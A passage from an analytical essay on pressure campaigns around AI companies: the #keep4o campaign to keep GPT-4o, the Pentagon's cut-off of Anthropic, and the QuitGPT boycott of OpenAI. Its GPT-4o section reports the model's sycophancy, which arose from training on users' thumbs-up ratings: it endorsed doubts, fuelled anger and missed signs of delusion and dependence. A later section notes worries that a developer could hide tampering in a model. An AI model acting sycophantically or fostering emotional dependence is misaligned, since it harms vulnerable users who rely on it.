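It is unclear how much cancelled subscriptions contributed to the reversal. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 as Default, Restores GPT-4o for Plus Subscribers* attributes it partly to cancellations but gives no number. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said usage had risen since the launch, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025). Altman also reversed the decision too quickly for lost subscriptions to show up in revenue, because people who cancel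 a monthly plan have usually already paid for the month. OpenAI was probably responding to complaints and the threat of cancellations.

The launch also went badly because the software that chose a model for each question broke down for part of the first day. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Restoring a familiar model was a quick way to calm customers while engineers fixed the new one.

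### A popular model with a safety problem

GPT-4o's critics objected mainly to its sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. This came partly from OpenAI's use of customers' approval in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the score that had limited sycophancy. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

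Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off about the update, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. Three days later, the company began rolling the update back, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o, the model it later restored, had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That admission is stronger evidence of a problem with the model than the cases collected by the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, which says that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for 15 months, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

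People who become attached to a model may also defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model intending it. If the quality that harms some users also makes others love the product, the developer will face the most resistance when it tries to remove that quality.

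In September 2025 OpenAI tried to reduce the risk without removing GPT-4o. It began sending individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, according to a post by Turley that Willison quoted. Many GPT-4o users saw this as secretly taking the model away.

### The retirement

In a public question-and-answer session that October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults for the time being.

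On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. The announcement did not mention safety as a reason.

OpenAI officials argued in meetings for retiring the model partly because the company had found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move people to safer alternatives, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a licensed copy of a *Wall Street Journal* article. A judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A company facing such claims has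 a reason not to say publicly that its product was dangerous, so the lack of any mention of safety in the announcement is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead with it on the announced date. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots for another seven weeks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use it through the API, the service that lets them build OpenAI's models into their own products.

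### What the campaigners wanted

The campaign took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" were more than three times as likely as the rest to demand rights or a say in the decision, although only 31 posts used such words.

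*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a much larger study published in August 2026, collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. The study used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to classify the posts using written definitions. It first discarded posts too vague to interpret, leaving 57,419. For each remaining post, it recorded the main theme, any reasons for keeping GPT-4o and any demands. It could record a demand for access and up to two other demands per post.

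Just under half of the remaining posts, 27,560, made at least one demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond to users or accept responsibility | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop or undo changes to how the model behaves, including safety measures | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
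| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for example by publishing it | 4% |
| Pay compensation | 1% |

These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the coding of reasons, but not yet the coding of demands, by having five AI models and one person classify the same 200 posts. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.76 for agreement on the main categories, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

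The study does not show how many people cancelled. If a post only announced that the user was leaving, called for a boycott or reported a move to a rival, Wu did not count it as making a demand unless it also asked for something else. Wu also did not count "No 4o, no subscription" as a reason for keeping the model. The closest measure is the 2.3 percent of posts that were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' models or access through the API. This probably understates how much users talked about leaving, because each post could have only one main theme, and an angry post that ended with a cancellation might count as a complaint about OpenAI's conduct.

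Still, Lai found few stories of people moving elsewhere. QuitGPT later asked people to leave ChatGPT, whereas these users mostly wanted to stay. Many thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so no rival could supply it. In Hirschman's terms, they relied on voice because exit offered them little. But their threat to cancel was believable because OpenAI had removed the model they were paying for.

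The users had a reasonable case. Some had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o, and a creative professional quoted by Lai called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. One customer wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* that OpenAI's support staff had promised in writing in June 2025 that no existing model would disappear when GPT-5 arrived. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and helped him manage chronic pain. For people like him, losing it abruptly could be dangerous too. Many users also resented being treated as a joke, and OpenAI had not helped by having GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch.

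Most of these demands are compatible with safety. A developer can give notice, explain its decision and treat grieving customers with respect while still withdrawing a harmful model. The demands to keep GPT-4o and to stop changing its behaviour are the ones that conflict with safety. The second category mixes complaints about hidden model switching and duller writing with objections to crisis warnings and to safeguards against emotional dependence, so the 21 percent figure does not show how many people oppose safety measures.

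### Why the first campaign won and the second lost

All three terms of the inequality L + R > C (lost profit, damage to reputation and the cost of conceding) changed between August and February.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of GPT-4o | Default model until the day of removal | 0.1% of users a day |
| Replacement | GPT-5, faulty on its first day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
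| Notice to individual users | None | 15 days |
| Legal risk | Press reports of delusions | 13 consolidated lawsuits |

In August, C was low. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers and some business customers, so bringing it back mostly meant putting it back in ChatGPT's menu. The extra computing cost was limited, because people chatting with GPT-4o would otherwise have been using GPT-5. Turley said that the removal was about simplicity and not cost, according to a summary of a Verge interview in brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI’s Nick Turley on GPT-5 rollout, GPT-4o retirement, and a simpler ChatGPT* (2025). The complaints raised R because they threatened to overshadow the company's most important launch of the year.

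By February OpenAI risked losing far fewer customers, but the 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it again for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. The *Journal* estimated that the group could still number hundreds of thousands.

Suppose 500,000 people each paid $20 a month, and a fifth of them cancelled for a year. OpenAI would lose 100,000 × $240, or $24 million, in revenue, and less than that in profit. If keeping the model for another year led to three more lawsuits that cost $10 million each, OpenAI would lose $30 million by conceding, more than it would lose from the cancellations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few serious injuries can cost more than the loss of many subscriptions.

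Retiring GPT-4o could not undo the harm alleged in existing lawsuits, so C includes only the risk from further use. That risk had grown by February. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT on 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's return. OpenAI could no longer claim to be unaware of the allegations, and a jury might punish it more severely for continuing to sell the model. A second reversal would also have brought headlines about OpenAI keeping a chatbot that families blamed for deaths. R, which had favoured the campaign in August, now worked at least partly against it.

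Safety concerns do not fully explain why OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because it left the model in the API. But the people most attached to the model mostly used ChatGPT, so removing it there would have reduced much of the risk.

OpenAI had also met some of the campaign's demands in the meantime. It says that users' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a study of 668,000 Reddit posts, found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. With a more acceptable replacement, fewer people had a reason to fight for the old model. Whether these changes made ChatGPT less safe depends on whether the newer models are only friendlier or also more inclined to agree with users.

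The first campaign therefore won a delay of six months. It would count as a success under the measure in King's 2011 study, since OpenAI publicly promised within days to do what the users asked. OpenAI has continued to give notice of retirements, although the 15 days it gave for GPT-4o fell short of the "plenty" it had promised. When it announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire two of ChatGPT's voice modes, it gave a month's warning, according to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

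OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Some supporters now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that anyone can run it, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). That would permanently settle their complaint about continuity, but OpenAI could no longer redirect a conversation with a suicidal user to a safer model, or withdraw GPT-4o again.

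## The Pentagon's cut-off of Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosen its rules on military use. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

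The cut-off was an enterprise boycott meant to remove safety restrictions. The government went further than an ordinary buyer can by trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

### Two exclusions

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

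That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

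Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that the law did not yet account for AI. An official may lawfully read one person's public posts, for example, but a model could combine millions of people's posts into individual profiles. Legislators did not have to consider that possibility when only humans could read the posts.

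Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His objection has a serious argument behind it, since Congress and the courts set limits on the military and voters can remove the politicians who command it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could hardly accept having to make such a call during an operation.

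Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The exclusions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot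 in good conscience" agree.

### What a supply-chain designation does

A supplier that loses an ordinary customer can still sell to everyone else and bid for that customer's business again later. A supply-chain designation also restricts what the Pentagon's contractors may use. A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners could keep using Claude for the airliners but would have to stop using it on the fighter contract.

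Congress created one version of this power in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of military computer systems. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A second version comes from a 2018 law that Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls rarely used. Hegseth invoked both laws against Anthropic in early March, in addition to the orders he and Trump had already posted on social media.

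| Government action | Who had to stop using or dealing with Anthropic | What the courts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military, even in its unrelated work | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
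| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post was potentially the most damaging of the four. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both sell to the military, and according to Particle News they also supply Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, the post would have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic. Lin called it a "secondary boycott", which puts pressure on a target through the companies that deal with it. The government later conceded that no law gave Hegseth this power.

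Anthropic told its customers from the start that the post went beyond the law. Its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left the vast majority of customers unaffected. That was a fair reading of the letter, but it could be hard to follow in practice. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because they had already built work done with Claude into their products. For some, the simplest way to comply would be to stop using Claude altogether.

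### The Pentagon's reasons in court

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the company had demanded a role in approving operations, questioned the use of its technology during one, and become increasingly hostile in the press.

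Much of this did not hold up. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government eventually dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. The alleged demand for a role in approving operations was Michael's description of the December conversation about exceptions. The alleged questioning was one Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

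Michael's own conduct also counted against the memo. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A department can negotiate with a supplier it distrusts, but a new contract would not prevent secret sabotage.

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She also said the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

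The government's best remaining argument is that nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so tests might miss something its developer has hidden. The government conceded that this is true of every developer's models, but said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin thought an officially declared loss of trust was not enough evidence of possible sabotage.

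The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more willing to leave that judgment to Hegseth. Anthropic had to bring a second case there because that court hears challenges under the 2018 law. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran.

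On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The ruling does not cancel Lin's, because it concerns a different law. But the judges disagree about how closely a court should examine the Pentagon's reasons.

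On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch.

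Outside court, relations have been less consistent than the public statements suggest. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. News reports that month said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. But in June, Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever". By then the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work.

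### What Anthropic stood to lose, and what it lost

The Pentagon's own purchases were a small part of Anthropic's business. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $14 billion, so losing the agreement would have cost it at most about 0.7 percent of its revenue.

Anthropic stood to lose much more revenue from its other customers than from the Pentagon. It told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, Hegseth's pressure on other buyers threatened 30 times as much revenue as the loss of the Pentagon's own agreement. Anthropic had a reason to make the estimate high, but the government offered no evidence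 against it.

The losses Anthropic could document were much smaller. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered their staff to stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, though Lin's order does not say how many left. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

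Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion by about the start of June, more than three times the February figure. Lin gave little weight to growth after March, because by then she had suspended most of the measures. The broadest ones were in force for less than a month, so nobody knows how many customers they would eventually have driven away. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout this growth, so Anthropic could evidently survive a ban limited to defence work.

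Parts of the technology industry supported Anthropic. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that the designation harmed companies with no part in the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed another supporting brief, and a group of investors including the Omidyar Network also filed one. The court's records list one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The trade associations were partly protecting their own members, who feared the same treatment. Filing a brief also costs far less than placing a large order for Claude. Consumers helped more directly, as downloads of Claude surged after the cut-off.

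Before selling shares to the public in the autumn, Anthropic warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic disclosed. Such warnings are weak evidence of how large a risk is, because companies can face lawsuits for leaving one out.

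### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted before the public dispute began. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use, and by January its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The punishment that followed seems to have produced no further concessions. Anthropic said after Hegseth's post that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and neither court's account mentions any later change to the two exclusions.

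The inequality L + R > C (lost profit plus damage to reputation, against the cost of conceding) helps explain why Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the last two. Dropping most of them did the company little harm, but it said that giving up the last two would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Conceding might also have upset employees and customers who had chosen Anthropic for its attitude to safety. C was therefore high, while the Pentagon's own purchases made up less than 1 percent of revenue. The secondary boycott could have raised L, but Anthropic could reasonably expect a court to block it.

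The government also weakened its threat later by arguing to Lin that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said. She took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. A supplier has no reason to concede if it expects to be punished even if it does.

Even so, the Pentagon had advantages that most boycotters lack. Its demand was precise, and a single contract clause would have met it. As one buyer, it did not have to persuade thousands of people to act together or rely on the kind of agreement between competitors that can break antitrust law. It could also replace Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the cut-off, so Anthropic lost the business by refusing but did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to.

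The First Amendment bars the government from using its powers to punish a company for its opinions, and Lin ruled that the government had done so here. It does not restrict private buyers, so a bank can drop a supplier because it dislikes what the chief executive says in interviews. Hegseth's January order was much easier to defend because it set one condition for every AI supplier, and a company that disliked the condition could sell to somebody else.

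A government that wanted safer AI could use the same method, for instance by refusing to buy any model unless the developer had published its safety tests. A developer with $100 million a year in government contracts would probably accept that condition because it costs little to meet, but it would refuse to delay a flagship model if the delay cost several times what the contracts were worth.

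## The QuitGPT boycott and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Hours after the government cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that had started weeks earlier over political donations, then became international news. Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced stricter contract terms on surveillance. QuitGPT's organisers cite the change as evidence that public pressure works, but employees, lawyers and journalists were also criticising the contract that weekend.

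### Donations and immigration enforcement

The campaign began in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it when public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Super PACs are political funds that may accept donations of any size. QuitGPT also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, screened job applicants' résumés with a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its website later listed objections to ChatGPT's effects on mental health, OpenAI's plans for advertising and the environmental cost of data centres.

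The organisers demanded only an end to the donations, and promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all giving to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's super PAC. OpenAI could not meet this demand by changing a company policy, because the money was the Brockmans' own. The company itself has given nothing to super PACs, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026). The couple gave a further $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs focused on AI.

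Scott Galloway, a marketing professor and podcaster, led a wider campaign in February called Resist and Unsubscribe. It asked people to cancel subscriptions with nine technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, and to avoid a second group of companies that worked with ICE. It left out Instagram because it needed the app to reach its supporters. The campaign recommended QuitGPT to anyone willing to take only one action, and QuitGPT's organisers say that Galloway later focused the whole campaign on ChatGPT.

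QuitGPT's focus on one company fits King's finding that boycotts naming several companies won fewer concessions. The historian Rutger Bregman similarly argued in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, citing the campaigns against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* was more sceptical, arguing that most consumers do not understand what they are buying from an AI company or what the alternatives are.

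### Counting the boycotters

QuitGPT's published total grew quickly, but it never measured how many people had stopped using ChatGPT:

| When | Claimed total | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | 17,000 | People who pledged online to quit |
| February | 700,000 | People who joined on the website or shared the campaign on social media |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared a message or signed up |
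| The same week | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news |
| June | 4 million | An estimate from signatures, share counts and app data |

Futurism reported the February total, and QuitGPT explained in a footnote what that total included. The March figures come from Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The June figure comes from Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT every day would count, as would someone who had never used it.

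MediaPost reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. The organisers later gave a much lower number, estimating that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. They gave this estimate in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. Psst.org did not verify it.

If 200,000 people each stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in 2026, so those 200,000 people would be less than 0.4 percent of the total. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* asked how many people would have to quit before the cancellations showed in OpenAI's revenue. Even a 1 percent fall in subscribers would take more than half a million cancellations.

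The organisers also said they had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so they must have calculated this figure. It implies that the company loses about $31 in value for each dollar of lost annual revenue.

### What the app data show

Independent estimates published by Sensor Tower, a company that tracks mobile apps, confirm that many people reacted to the Pentagon deal (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged 200 percent above the previous month's level. One-star reviews rose 775 percent on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. QuitGPT's organisers later said uninstalls had risen almost 600 percent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for Saturday.

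Uninstalls can rise 295 percent even if only a small share of users leave. Suppose ChatGPT's app had 100 million American users, and 100,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, deleted it on an ordinary day. A 295 percent rise would bring the number to 395,000, and the extra 295,000 would be about 0.3 percent of users. If uninstalls averaged three times the ordinary level for four days, the extra uninstalls would total 800,000, or 0.8 percent of users.

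These numbers are invented, and Lee does not give the real daily rate. If that rate were 0.5 percent, Saturday's extra uninstalls would be about 1.5 percent of users. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription, and a person who deletes it can still open ChatGPT in a browser.

According to Sensor Tower, the number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends anyway. Compared with the previous week, the number of users was down only 2 percent, while visits to the website were down 17 percent. On the Monday, the number of people using the app worldwide rose 3 percent.

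### Claude's new users

Many people who left ChatGPT wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, which made the episode a buycott as well as a boycott. Users posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. QuitGPT recommended Claude, Google's Gemini, and smaller services such as Confer and Lumo that it considered better for privacy.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store on 28 February. It had ranked 124th a month earlier. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday 27 February and 51 percent the next day. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) put the Saturday rise at 88 percent, so these figures are rough. Claude also led Apple's charts in six other countries,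 including Germany and Canada. Spending inside the app grew by 28 percent on the Friday and 25 percent on the Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

Claude was already climbing before the Pentagon dispute. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. They lifted Claude from 42nd place into the top ten, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A new feature also let people import the memory that another chatbot had stored about them. Similarweb, another data company, warned that politics might not explain the whole surge. Gemini also gained downloads faster than usual, although its maker had no part in the dispute.

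First place in the store is also weak evidence of total use, because the ranking reflects new downloads. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If Claude's audience had doubled and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost 1.7 percent of its audience. The buycott therefore mattered much more to Anthropic than the boycott did to OpenAI. It brought Anthropic customers in the same week the government was trying to drive them away. It also rewarded a company that had accepted most military uses of its models and refused only two.

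### The new contract terms

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract on 28 February and added new language on 2 March. The original language allowed the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", with some limits.

| Subject | Terms of 28 February | Change of 2 March | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance | Information about Americans that the military collects while watching foreigners |
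| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered if "personal or identifiable" | Data without names that a model could link to people |
| Intelligence agencies | Could use the models within existing law | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement | OpenAI did not publish the wording |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned only where law or policy requires human control | None | Any use that law and policy allow without human control |

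The change on purchased data was the most important. American companies sell records of people's phone locations, browsing and spending. Axios' *Scoop* explained that the first version restricted only "private information", which would have left such records available. Anthropic had feared this use of them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). OpenAI says its models cannot power such weapons because they run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. In principle, though, a weapon with a data link could take instructions from a model running elsewhere.

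Other lawyers focused on the promise that nobody would "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. American law lets the National Security Agency (NSA) target a foreigner abroad and keep the messages that Americans exchange with that person. The government calls this collection incidental, so another part of the department could argue that similar work was not intentional surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the new wording was better but the word "intentionally" was easy for the government to get around. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, noted that "tracking" and "monitoring" could mean watching someone over time. If so, a single query for everyone who attended a certain mosque and then booked a trip might be allowed.

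The promise also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could read it as banning only surveillance that is already illegal, although critics were worried about lawful surveillance. Outsiders could not settle these doubts because OpenAI had published only a few paragraphs of the contract, and definitions elsewhere in a contract can change what a clause means. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

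The amendment met only part of what the boycotters wanted. It did not address their original demand, which concerned the donations. After the Pentagon deal, they also called on OpenAI to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI moved closer to their position on surveillance but not on weapons. The change on surveillance still counts as a concession by the standard of the boycott studies.

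### Why OpenAI changed the contract

The Decoder credited both employees who questioned the deal and users who cancelled. The timing is consistent with both groups having contributed. Sam Altman announced the deal on Friday night, and uninstalls jumped on Saturday. Over the weekend Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. By Monday he had asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract, and that day he told employees that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". QuitGPT had scheduled a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters for Tuesday 3 March, by which time the new terms were public.

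Altman wrote this explanation for his staff first and shared it on X afterwards, which suggests he was worried about their reaction. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it, and his post drew nearly 500,000 views. OpenAI would find it much harder to replace researchers like McLaughlin than subscribers who pay $20 a month.

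The amendment's content also suggests that people who had read the contract closely prompted it. The new clause closed a gap involving commercially purchased data, while boycotters talked about killer robots and Trump's donors. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, TechRadar reported. Lawyers and journalists had been raising those questions all weekend.

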